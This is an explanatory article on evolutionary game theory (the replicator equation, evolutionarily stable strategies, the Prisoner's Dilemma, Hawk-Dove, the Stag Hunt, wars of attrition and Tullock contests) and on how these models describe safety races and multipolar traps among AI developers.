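# Evolutionary game theory models of races and multipolar traps, and how they apply to AI development

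## Populations, payoffs and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread or die out in a population when each one's success depends on how common the others are. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain why animals show restraint in fights. Economists and philosophers then used it to study human conventions and conflicts, and since about 2019 researchers have used it to model competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI).

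Precautions such as testing take time and money. The AI models examine whether careful developers will disappear if those who skip precautions move faster. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), an overview of the field's mathematics, describes the concern that companies racing to deploy an AI product may drop ethical and safety checks to reach the market first. Whether carelessness takes over depends on what each kind of developer earns against each kind of rival, and on how those earnings turn into growth.

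### Four payoffs

Suppose two companies are working on competing products. Each can take precautions ("cooperate" in game theory) or skip them ("defect"). Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The table gives the payoff to the company choosing the row.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

By convention, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation to defect against a cooperator, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" of a cooperator whose rival defects. A company that defects by skipping precautions gets 5 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a careless one. Defecting therefore gives the higher payoff whatever the other company does, but if both companies defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got from mutual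 cooperation.

Any game with the order T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. Here that average is 2.5, so the requirement holds. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone.

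The payoffs in a real AI race may not follow this order. A careless company that loses everything in an accident may earn less than a careful one, and much of the modelling work is about finding when the order holds.

### From players to populations

In classical game theory, players reason about a table like this one to choose their moves. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price dropped the assumption that players reason. They wanted to explain why many animals hold back when they fight. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks don't attack an opponent that has exposed its side. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would be bad for the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) argued that selection between groups is effective only in special circumstances, so restraint must somehow benefit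 the individual animal.

To test this, they treated a strategy as a fixed rule for fighting that an animal does not choose, and payoffs as contributions to reproductive success. Winning a contest added 60 points, a serious injury subtracted 100, and a scratch subtracted 2. Each uninjured animal also gained up to 20 points for the time and energy saved by a short contest. They then simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. "Hawk" always uses dangerous tactics and stops only when it is badly hurt or its opponent runs. "Mouse" never uses dangerous tactics and flees at once from an opponent that does. "Retaliator" uses them only in response to an opponent's dangerous move.

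Hawks did very well against Mice, averaging 80 points a contest. But in a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Hawk, and against Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 while a Mouse averaged 19.5. Mice would therefore increase and Hawks would decline, even if the animals had no foresight and no concern for the species. This happens because a strategy's payoff depends on which strategies its opponents use.

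That idea was older than the 1973 paper. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher used it to explain why most species have about as many males as females. The scarcer sex leaves more grandchildren per head, so selection pushes the ratio back towards equality. Richard Lewontin was the first to apply game theory explicitly to evolution, in 1961, but Maynard Smith and Price brought the approach into wide use. Many social scientists adopted it after Maynard Smith's book of 1982 and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* of 1984. Strategies can also spread without inheritance, because people imitate those who are doing well or learn from their own results, and this is the more natural reading for companies.

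### Strategies that resist invasion

Maynard Smith and Price needed a test for which strategies would last. Their answer was the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: roughly, a strategy such that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. For the exact version, write E(A, B) for the expected payoff to strategy A when it meets strategy B. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J:

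1. E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I); and
2. if those two payoffs are equal, then E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The first condition covers the start of an invasion, when newcomers meet almost only incumbents. If newcomers earn less against incumbents than incumbents earn against each other, their numbers shrink. The second condition covers ties. If newcomers do exactly as well as incumbents, selection does not remove them, and their numbers can drift upwards by chance until they begin to meet one another. The outcome then depends on which type earns more against newcomers. Suppose two A-players earn 2 each when they meet, and every other pairing earns both players 1. A population of B-players is at a Nash equilibrium, because a lone A-player also earns 1. But once A-players begin to meet each other, they earn more than the B-players and replace them.

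Retaliator, the winning strategy in the 1973 simulation, is a borderline ESS. Maynard Smith and Price classed it as an ESS because no other strategy did better against it, although Mouse did equally well. But Mice and Retaliators never start a dangerous fight with each other, and each earns 29.0 against either type, so Retaliator fails the second condition if it is read strictly. Mice can therefore drift in among the Retaliators. A fourth strategy, "Prober-Retaliator", occasionally tries a dangerous move and presses on if the opponent does not hit back. It averages 56.7 against Mice. Once Mice make up more than about 7 per cent of the population, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

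In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors earn 1 against each other and a lone cooperator among them earns 0, so defection is evolutionarily stable on the first condition alone. Cooperators earn 3 against each other, but a lone defector among them earns 5, so cooperation is not stable. Because the test compares incumbents with invaders and ignores how well the population does overall, a population earning 1 each can be stable when one earning 3 each is not.

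Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS. The definition is also static, so it doesn't describe how a population reaches a stable state or how quickly.

### Deriving the replicator equation

The missing account of change came from two mathematicians at Queen's University in Ontario, Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Their derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose that n_i individuals use strategy i in a population of N, so that the strategy's share is s_i = n_i/N. Each individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring. Let every group grow exponentially at its own rate r_i:

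dn_i/dt = r_i n_i

Adding the groups together, the whole population grows at the average rate r̄, in which each strategy's rate counts in proportion to its share:

dN/dt = r̄ N

Now differentiate the share n_i/N. Growth in the numerator adds r_i s_i, and growth in the denominator takes away r̄ s_i, which leaves:

ds_i/dt = s_i (r_i − r̄)

Up to this point there is no game, only bookkeeping that holds for any set of growing groups. The game enters when Taylor and Jonker set each growth rate equal to the strategy's payoff f_i, which itself depends on the current mix of strategies. Writing f̄ for the population's average payoff:

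ds_i/dt = s_i (f_i − f̄)

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. According to Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later coined the name, following Richard Dawkins, and also recognised that the equation is closely related to much older ones in population ecology and genetics.

The equation tracks shares, not absolute numbers, so "disappear" in the opening question means shrinking to a negligible share of the industry. Careful developers could hire more people every year and still disappear in this sense if careless developers grew faster.

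With only two strategies the equation becomes simpler still. Let x be the share of cooperators, so that 1 − x is the share of defectors and the average payoff is f̄ = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. Subtracting this average from f_C gives (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and therefore:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

The last factor sets the direction of change, so the strategy that earns more becomes more common. For a given payoff gap, the factor x(1 − x) makes change fastest when the population is evenly split and very slow when either strategy is rare. Change stops at x = 0 and x = 1, where one strategy is absent.

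With the payoffs from the table, a cooperator earns 3x on average, because it meets another cooperator with probability x. A defector earns 5x + 1(1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The difference f_C − f_D is −(1 + x), which is negative for every possible mix. In an evenly split population, cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors 3, and x falls at a rate of 0.375 per unit of time. From any starting mix that includes at least one defector, the cooperators' share falls toward zero without ever reaching it. If developers' payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma and developers spread in this way, the share of careful developers will also shrink toward zero.

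The ESS test and the replicator equation usually give the same stable states. Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from certain degenerate cases, a population at an evolutionarily stable state returns to it after a small disturbance. With two strategies, the test and the equation always give the same stable states. With three or more, a population can settle into a mix that fails the ESS test. If generations come in discrete steps instead of overlapping, it can also overshoot a state that passes the test and spiral away from it.

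### What the equation takes for granted

Four assumptions are built into this derivation and its use with a payoff table:

- The population is very large, so chance has no influence on which strategy wins.
- Individuals meet at random, and the probability of meeting a given strategy equals that strategy's share.
- Copying is faithful: an offspring or an imitator takes over exactly the strategy of its model.
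- No new strategies appear. One that starts with a share of zero stays there, however well it would have done.

The replicator equation has no way to introduce a strategy that is absent from the population, so a population consisting only of cooperators stays cooperative for ever, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The assumption that players meet at random matters just as much. When players on a grid meet only their immediate neighbours, cooperators and defectors can coexist for some payoff values, even though defecting still gives the higher payoff in every encounter. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that imitation accounts for about 62 per cent of people's strategic choices, which leaves a good deal to other kinds of learning.

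A fifth assumption is that all types would grow equally fast without the game. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, point out that the replicator equation, still the most widely used in the field, assumes this by attributing every difference in growth to the game. Their example is a yeast that uses resources to make an enzyme that turns sucrose into glucose. About 99 per cent of the glucose drifts to neighbouring cells, so the yeast looks like a cooperator surrounded by free-riders, and biologists expected non-producers to take over. In the laboratory the two kinds coexisted, in large part because the 1 per cent that producers keep gives them a growth advantage when they are rare. In one numerical case with the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma, Tarnita and Traulsen found that cooperators survive alongside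 defectors once their growth rate without the game is more than 25 per cent higher than the defectors'.

They exempt the study of human social behaviour from their criticism because the replicator equation may work as well there as any alternative. Still, a careful AI developer might have a similar private advantage, such as cheaper capital or customers who pay extra for reliability. Leaving that advantage out of the payoff table would mean dismissing the developer's chances too early.

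### Why these models attract people who worry about traps

In a multipolar trap, each of several competitors must sacrifice something it values or lose its place to rivals that do. Once all of them have made the sacrifice, none has gained on the others and all are worse off. An essay on "Moloch" by the blogger Scott Alexander did much to popularize the idea. People who write about AI often apply it to safety, arguing that every developer would like to be careful but would lose its place to less careful rivals if it were.

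The replicator equation appeals to researchers who model multipolar traps because it separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. The payoff difference f_C − f_D determines which strategy spreads, while the average payoff f̄ measures how well the population is doing and does not appear in the two-strategy equation. With the payoffs used here, f̄ = 1 + 3x − x², so the average payoff falls from 3 to 1 as the share of cooperators, x, falls from 1 to 0. Nothing in the dynamics counteracts this decline, and it can happen without anyone in the population being malicious or mistaken.

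Models of AI development add a mechanism that could produce such payoffs. In the multi-team model in *To regulate or not* (2019), teams divide a fixed market benefit in proportion to their development speed. A team that speeds up by skipping precautions therefore takes part of its gain from the teams that do not, unless it is caught and its product goes unused. There is some evidence that people respond to this kind of pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move and their own position in the race, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

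## When defection takes over and when it does not

With two strategies, the replicator equation has four typical outcomes. Defection wins, cooperation wins, the two coexist, or the starting shares decide. A cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P, so the payoff difference that drives the equation is:

f_C − f_D = (1 − x)(S − P) − x(T − R)

Here T − R is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and P − S is what it gains by defecting against a defector. Game theorists often call T − R "greed" and P − S "fear". Because f_C − f_D is linear in x, its signs at x = 0 and x = 1 determine the outcome.

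| Best choice against a cooperator | Best choice against a defector | Outcome | Standard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect (T > R) | Defect (P > S) | Defection wins | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Cooperate (R > T) | Cooperate (S > P) | Cooperation wins | Harmony game |
| Defect (T > R) | Cooperate (S > P) | The two coexist at x* | Hawk-Dove |
| Cooperate (R > T) | Defect (P > S) | Cooperation wins from above x*, defection from below | Stag Hunt |

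The share x* is the interior rest point, the mix at which both strategies earn the same and the shares stop changing:

x* = (P − S) / (P − S + R − T)

The share of cooperators at which both strategies earn the same payoff lies between 0 and 1 only in Hawk-Dove and the Stag Hunt. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) adds the special case in which R = T and P = S. The strategies then earn the same payoff in every mix, so selection doesn't change their shares.

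### Coexistence: Hawk-Dove

Hawk-Dove is a simplified version of the contests that Maynard Smith and Price simulated. Two animals compete for a territory worth V. Two Doves share it and get V/2 each. A Dove gives way to a Hawk, so the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets 0. Two Hawks fight until one wins V and the other suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.

If C is greater than V, a Hawk that meets a Hawk loses on average, and a Dove in its place would lose nothing. Each strategy therefore does best when it is rare. Writing z for the share of Hawks, *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2016) gives the equation as:

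dz/dt = (C/2) z(1 − z)(V/C − z)

Hawks increase when their share of the population is below V/C, the value of the prize divided by the cost of a fight, and decline when it is above. With V = 2 and C = 10, the population settles at 20 per cent Hawks, and every animal earns 0.8, compared with 1 if all were Doves. Doubling the cost of a fight to 20 halves the share of Hawks and raises everyone's payoff to 0.9. When fights cost far more than the prize is worth, nearly all animals play Dove, and *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) gives this as the reason real contests so rarely escalate.

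Coexistence can be less steady when players act on old information. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018) describes a model in which players imitate others based on payoffs from some time ago. With a short delay, the population still settles at the rest point, but with a long delay it oscillates around that point.

If C is less than V, fighting another Hawk has a higher payoff than giving way, and Hawk-Dove becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The game between the two companies in the opening section can change in the other direction, from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Hawk-Dove. Suppose that skipping precautions causes accidents that lower a company's payoff by L on average and hurt nobody else. T then falls to 5 − L and P to 1 − L, while R and S stay at 3 and 0.

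- If L is below 1, defection still wins.
- If L is between 1 and 2, careful and careless companies coexist, with a share of L − 1 careful.
- If L is above 2, precautions pay whatever the rival does, and cooperation wins.

As L rises from 0 to 1, the long-run average payoff falls from 1 to 0, because every company ends up careless and bears the accident costs. The average then rises, reaching 3 when L is 2. Accident costs that are too small to change which strategy has the higher payoff therefore make the industry poorer without making it safer.

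### A threshold: the Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's about two hunters. Together they can catch a stag, but either can desert to catch a hare alone. In Miękisz's version the stag is worth 10, which the hunters share, and a hare is worth 3. Hunting stag therefore earns 5 with a partner and 0 without one, while hunting hare always earns 3. Writing x for the share of stag hunters:

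dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 3)

The interior rest point is at 3/5 stag hunters, but here it is unstable. A population that starts with 61 per cent stag hunters ends with everyone hunting stag and earning 5, while one that starts with 59 per cent ends with everyone hunting hare and earning 3. Both end states are evolutionarily stable, so the payoffs alone don't determine which one the population reaches.

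Hare is the risk-dominant strategy because it earns more against an even mix of both strategies, 3 compared with 2.5 for stag. In two-strategy games like this one, the risk-dominant strategy also wins from the wider range of starting shares. Miękisz describes one way cooperators can overcome this disadvantage. If players can move between two regions and go where their own strategy earns more, cooperators gather in one region. For many parameter values, they then take over most of the population, even when both regions started below the threshold.

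A safety standard that is worth adopting only once most competitors have adopted it would have the structure of a Stag Hunt. A government could subsidise adoption until the share of adopters passed that threshold and then stop, because the standard would continue to spread without the subsidy.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

No such push works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defectors always earn 1 + x more than cooperators, so the cooperators' share falls from any mixed start:

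dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

This equation has an exact solution, in which x/√(1 − x²) shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). The share of cooperators takes about 6.55 units of time to fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. It reaches a half after 2.5 units, and the rest of the decline takes about 4.05. Defection spreads faster at the beginning because defectors earn 2 more than cooperators when defectors are rare, but only 1 more when cooperators are rare.

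Doubling every payoff would halve the time in these units, so converting them to years requires an estimate of how quickly a payoff advantage turns into market share.

Over those 6.55 units the average payoff falls from 2.99 to 1.03, passing 2.25 when half the players still cooperate.

### Why selection can lower the average payoff

Selection can lower everyone's payoff even though it always favours the strategy with the higher payoff, because payoffs in a game change as the population changes. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, as biologists often state it, holds that a population's average fitness never decreases. But *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) points out that the theorem assumes each type has a fixed fitness.

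When players switch from cooperation to defection, they raise the average payoff by moving to the strategy with the higher current payoff. But they also leave fewer cooperators for everyone to meet, which lowers the payoff to both strategies. In an evenly split population, the first effect raises the average payoff by 0.56 per unit of time and the second lowers it by 1.31, for a net loss of 0.75.

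The loss arises because a player that switches to defection gains less than its opponent loses. Against a cooperator, the player gains 2, but its opponent's payoff drops from 3 to 0. Against a defector, the player gains 1, and its opponent's payoff drops from 5 to 1. Defection still spreads under the replicator equation because the player keeps its gain, while the larger loss falls on whomever it meets.

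If both players always received the same payoff from an encounter, so that T equalled S, this conflict would disappear and the average payoff could never fall. In other games, the average can both fall and rise. In the Stag Hunt above, if 55 per cent of the population starts as stag hunters, the average payoff falls from 2.86 to 2.55 and then recovers to 3 as the last stag hunters switch to hare. *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026) shows that when a population cycles between strategies, the average can rise and fall repeatedly while its long-run mean stays constant.

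### What makes defection persistent

In this model, defection returns after any shock that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Suppose a government orders every company to take precautions, 99 per cent obey, and the order then lapses. After 6.55 units of time, 99 per cent of companies are careless again. If all of them had obeyed, cooperation would have lasted only until one company defected. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a blog post about Alexander's essay, argues that this drift towards universal defection fits his description of a multipolar trap better than the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma does, because two players who meet once cannot outcompete or replace anyone.

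A permanent change in payoffs, however, can lead to full cooperation. With accident costs of L = 2.5, for instance, the population would move there under the same equation from any starting mix that included a few cooperators. Repeated encounters and fixed networks of neighbours can also protect cooperators, and in a small population they can sometimes take over by chance.

### Many players: the public goods game

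Companies may also share something they all help maintain, such as public trust in their products. The standard model for this is the public goods game. Each of n players can pay a cost c into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of r, and all n players share it equally, whether or not they paid.

A player who contributes gets back only rc/n of its own money. The contributions of others are worth the same to it either way, so they cancel out of the comparison:

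f_C − f_D = rc/n − c = −c(1 − r/n)

If r is greater than 1 but less than n, each player does better by not contributing, although all would do better if everyone contributed. In a group of five with c = 1 and r = 3, full cooperation gives each player 2. A single defector among four contributors gets 2.4, and universal defection gives everyone 0. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) treats this as the many-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the replicator equation, defection takes over, as it does in the two-player game.

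If r stays the same, defection takes over faster in larger groups. The share of contributors falls from 99 to 1 per cent in about 23 units of time in groups of five, but in only 9.5 in groups of a hundred, because each contributor gets back very little of its own contribution. If r is greater than n, each contributor gets back more from its own contribution than it put in, so cooperation takes over.

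### Where these predictions stop

The four-way classification holds because f_C − f_D is a straight line in x, and additional influences on growth can make it curved. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) adds two from ecology, crowding and the difficulty of finding a mate when one's type is rare. A Prisoner's Dilemma can then have two interior rest points, one stable, so a minority of cooperators can survive if it starts large enough.

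In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, defection, earns more in every possible mix of the two. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the shares of any two strategies grows or shrinks at a rate equal to their payoff difference, so a dominated strategy always dies out if the strategy that dominates it is present. Players who imitate and learn may not behave as the replicator equation assumes, but the same result holds for any process in which better-paid strategies always have higher growth rates. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (Hofbauer and Weibull, 1996) identifies a condition that is sufficient for eliminating dominated strategies and close to necessary.

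Many plausible processes fall outside these results. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, built a counterexample from rock-paper-scissors. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −2, which keeps the population cycling. They added a "feeble twin" of scissors, which behaves the same way but scores slightly less in every encounter. Players compare their own payoff with that of a strategy picked at random from the full list, and switch at a rate proportional to the gain. When rock or paper is doing badly, some of its players switch to the twin because it does better, even though scissors would do better still. With a handicap of up to 0.31, the twin's share of the population keeps returning to at least 10 per cent. In a variant where a loss scores −1.1, the twin survives even if this rule makes up only a tenth of the process and the replicator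 equation makes up the rest.

That result requires a population that never settles down, which cannot happen in a two-strategy Prisoner's Dilemma. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) note in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that cooperation still dies out there if players switch only to strategies with higher payoffs than their own. But people do not always make that comparison. A player might instead look for someone who behaves differently, try a second time if the first person they meet behaves as they do, and then copy that person with a probability that depends only on the other's success. Players of the common strategy need the second try more often, which helps the rare strategy. When two strategies have fixed payoffs, the worse one survives under this rule if its payoff is more than half that of the better one. At 80 per cent of the better payoff, it keeps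 a third of the population.

This would not rescue cooperators when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, because a rare cooperator among defectors earns almost nothing and so attracts few imitators. The outcome might differ if the payoff gap between careful and careless companies were smaller. Mertikopoulos and Viossat also cite work in which a tendency to follow the majority sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Using the replicator equation therefore means assuming how companies copy each other, which is an empirical question.

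*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) keeps the replicator equation but replaces expected payoffs with a logarithmic score. Cooperation then takes over in the Prisoner's Dilemma from every starting mix. The score multiplies each payoff by the logarithm of the probability of the opponent's move. These logarithms are negative, so larger payoffs lead to a worse score. When the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperation scores −2.08 and defection −4.16.

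This does not contradict the theorems about dominated strategies, because payoffs in this model do not determine growth in the usual way. The score comes from Bayesian inference, which treats each strategy as a hypothesis about what the opponent will do. A strategy with larger payoffs counts as a hypothesis that predicts more events and is therefore less likely. The model describes how an agent plans its move, not how companies gain market share. It also leads to universal defection in the Harmony game, where cooperation is best for everyone. No one knows yet whether any practical learning algorithm behaves this way, so the result gives little reason to expect careful companies to win a race in which higher payoffs mean faster growth.

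Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a result by Lorens Imhof that applies when random shocks hit everyone who plays the same strategy at once. Defectors can then die out despite their higher average payoff if their growth is volatile enough. Volatility lowers long-run growth. For example, a loss of 50 per cent followed by a gain of 50 per cent leaves only 75 per cent of the original. Careless developers may well have more volatile fortunes than careful ones. With the payoffs used here, however, the variance of defectors' growth would have to exceed that of cooperators by more than 4, which means a standard deviation above 2 on growth rates that average between 1 and 5.

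## How selection drives escalation

In the games so far, each player had two fixed options. Many contests instead depend on how much each side is willing to spend, and any competitor can be slightly outspent by another. Selection can then push spending up until competitors are no better off than if they had never entered.

### Waiting out a rival

Some animals settle a dispute by displaying at each other until one of them leaves. Neither gets hurt, but both lose time and energy. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, modelled this kind of contest, now known as the war of attrition. Two contestants want a prize worth v. Each has a limit on how much time and energy it will use before it leaves, and the one with the higher limit wins. Both use only the amount set by the lower limit, because the contest ends when the loser leaves.

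No single limit is evolutionarily stable. If everyone has the limit m, each contestant wins half the time and earns v/2 − m on average. A newcomer with a slightly higher limit always wins and earns v − m, so limits rise. But once m is above v/2, the average payoff is negative, and a newcomer that leaves at once does better, earning 0.

A stable strategy must therefore be random, with limits drawn from some distribution. Against opponents who use that distribution, every limit must earn the same, or the better ones would spread. Let p(x) be the density of limits at x and P(m) the share of limits below m. Suppose a contestant raises its own limit from m to m + δ, where δ is very small. This makes a difference only if the opponent is still there at m, which has probability 1 − P(m), and the extra wait then costs δ. With probability p(m)δ, the opponent leaves during the extra wait and the contestant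 wins v. The gain and the cost balance when:

v p(m) = 1 − P(m)

The solution is an exponential distribution:

p(x) = (1/v) e^(−x/v)

The average limit under this distribution is v. The contest ends at the lower of the two contestants' limits, which averages v/2. Each contestant therefore spends v/2 on average, and together they spend v, the full value of the prize. Since each wins half the time, its expected gain is v/2 − v/2 = 0. With a prize of 100, each contestant spends more than 50 in 37 per cent of contests, so their combined spending exceeds the prize. In 14 per cent, each spends more than 100, so even the winner would have done better to stay out.

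Every fixed limit also earns 0 against this distribution, so stability depends on the second ESS condition, which covers ties. Against a newcomer with a fixed limit m, the random strategy earns 2v e^(−m/v) − v, while newcomers earn v/2 − m against each other. The random strategy's advantage is smallest when m is about 0.69v, where it is still 0.19v, so no fixed limit can invade.

The prize v is the difference between winning and losing. For two birds that want the same territory, it is the number of extra offspring the winner can raise there compared with the next-best site. Fighting uses up this difference on average, so an expected gain of zero means that the birds do as well as if they had gone straight to the next-best site. Maynard Smith notes that the best outcome for the group would be a very short contest with a random winner.

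He also showed that selection opposes any display that reveals how long an animal will continue a contest, because an opponent can exploit the information. Consistent with this, contests between Siamese fighting fish varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end.

A visible difference between the contestants, even one unrelated to strength, can prevent most of the waste. Suppose the first to arrive at a territory is always prepared to bear losses greater than v, and the second always leaves at once. If each animal is equally often first and second, it gains v/2 on average and loses nothing. An animal that ignores the order of arrival does worse, because whenever it arrives second, its opponent will not give way. The opposite convention, in which the first to arrive leaves, is just as stable.

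The result that the contestants together spend the full value of the prize also depends on their valuing it equally. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) consider contestants who each know only their own valuation. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both sides follow the same rule, the winner values the prize at 2/3 on average, and the two together spend an average of 1/3, or half that value. The model also has many stable outcomes in which one recognisable group is aggressive and the other usually gives way early. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that similar reasoning applies to two companies trying to create the same patentable invention when neither knows the other's research costs.

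### Competing for a share of the prize

In a war of attrition, the loser's limit determines what both sides pay. In a research race, each competitor pays for its own effort whether or not it wins. Economists often model such races with a contest that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Each of n players spends an amount x_i, and its chance of winning the prize V equals its share of total spending X:

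payoff to player i = V x_i/X − x_i

A rational player raises its spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. Differentiating the payoff gives the condition V(X − x_i)/X² = 1. If all players spend the same amount x, then X = nx, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each player's spending in the Nash equilibrium is therefore:

x = (n − 1)V/n²

With a prize of 100 and three players, each spends 22.2. Together they spend 66.7, which leaves each with an average gain of 11.1.

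Selection in a small population gives a different answer. Suppose one newcomer spends y while the other n − 1 players spend x. In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer proposed a stability test for this case, which compares the newcomer's payoff with what the others earn while the newcomer is present. Total spending is y + (n − 1)x, and the newcomer's payoff minus that of any other player is:

(y − x) [V/(y + (n − 1)x) − 1]

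If total spending is below V, the bracket is positive, so a newcomer that spends more than the others comes out ahead of them. If total spending is above V, a newcomer that spends less comes out ahead. Only when the players together spend exactly V does every newcomer fall behind. The stable level is therefore:

x = V/n

For the same prize and three players, this is 33.3 each. The whole prize is spent and nobody gains anything on average.

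| Players | Nash spending each | Stable spending each | Share of prize spent, Nash | Share of prize spent, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 99% | 100% |

### Doing better than rivals

The two answers differ because a player can lower its own payoff and still gain on its rivals. If three players each spend 22.2, each earns 11.1. If one then raises its spending to 33.3, its payoff falls to 9.5, but each rival's payoff falls to 6.3 because the rival is now less likely to win. A rational player would not make this change, but under selection the higher spender's strategy spreads because it now has the highest payoff in the population.

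Reducing spending is just as hard. When all three players spend 33.3, they earn nothing. If one cuts its spending to 22.2, its payoff rises to 2.8, but each rival's rises to 4.2, so the player that cut back still has the lowest payoff.

Biologists call it spite when an individual harms itself to harm others more. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) uses this concept to challenge the claim that only companies that maximise profit survive competition. A company with enough market power to hurt its rivals can lower its own chance of survival and still be more likely to survive than they are.

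Selection favours spite only if the rivals it harms make up a large part of the population. If thousands of players are divided at random into groups of three, a high spender harms only two others, and selection favours the Nash level of 22.2. A few AI developers who all compete for the same market are closer to the small population, where spending reaches 33.3.

Companies can reach the same result by copying success, without anyone intending harm. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) models an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, in which companies choose how much to produce and usually copy the most successful one. They all sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above the cost of producing one more unit, the company with the largest output makes the most profit. The others copy it, output rises and the price falls until the profit on each unit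 is gone. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other games, including Tullock contests and the use of shared resources. Buyers in the oligopoly gain what the companies lose, but whether anyone gains from extra effort in a contest depends on what that effort produces.

Total spending can exceed the prize. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, studied contests in which a player's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to a power r, so a player who spends twice as much as a rival is 2^r times as likely to win. At the stable level, total spending is r times the prize. With r = 1.5, three players spend a total of 150 on a prize of 100, and each loses 16.7 on average.

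*Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests* (Sano, 2009) finds it implausible that players would keep imitating each other when this leads to such losses. This objection is serious if players can leave the contest, because a company that expects to lose money can stop competing.

*Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) argues instead that the prize of 100 understates what is at stake. In a closed system, whatever the winner takes comes from the losers. If each of two losers gives up 50, the difference between winning and losing is 150, and total spending never exceeds that. Rational players competing over a difference of 150 would also spend 33.3 each when r = 1, the same as the stable level for a prize of 100. The argument fits a market where companies take each other's existing customers better than one where the winner creates new business. It also doesn't change the amount spent.

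### Escalation by small steps

Trees in a forest compete for light by growing taller than their neighbours. If all were half as tall, each would get the same light and need much less wood, but a slightly taller tree would then shade the rest. Biologists study such traits with invasion analysis, which takes a population in which every individual has the same trait and calculates how fast a rare newcomer with a slightly different trait would multiply. The method assumes that newcomers appear rarely, start in very small numbers and enter a population that has already stabilised.

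For a simple example, suppose that every tree in a forest of equal height collects 100 units of light, and that each metre above or below its neighbours adds or removes 6 units. A tree of height h pays 0.1h² to grow and maintain its trunk. The advantage of a newcomer of height h in a forest of height H is then:

s = 6(h − H) − 0.1(h² − H²)

The slope of s at h = H is called the selection gradient, and its sign shows the direction of selection. Here the gradient is 6 − 0.2H, where 6 is the competitive gain from another metre of height and 0.2H is the loss from growing it. In a forest of 15 metres, a 16-metre tree gains 6 units of light and loses 3.1 to the extra growth, so taller trees invade. At 30 metres the gain and the loss are equal, and newcomers of any other height do worse than the existing trees. In some models, though, a population at a zero gradient splits in two because newcomers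 on both sides of it do better than the existing type.

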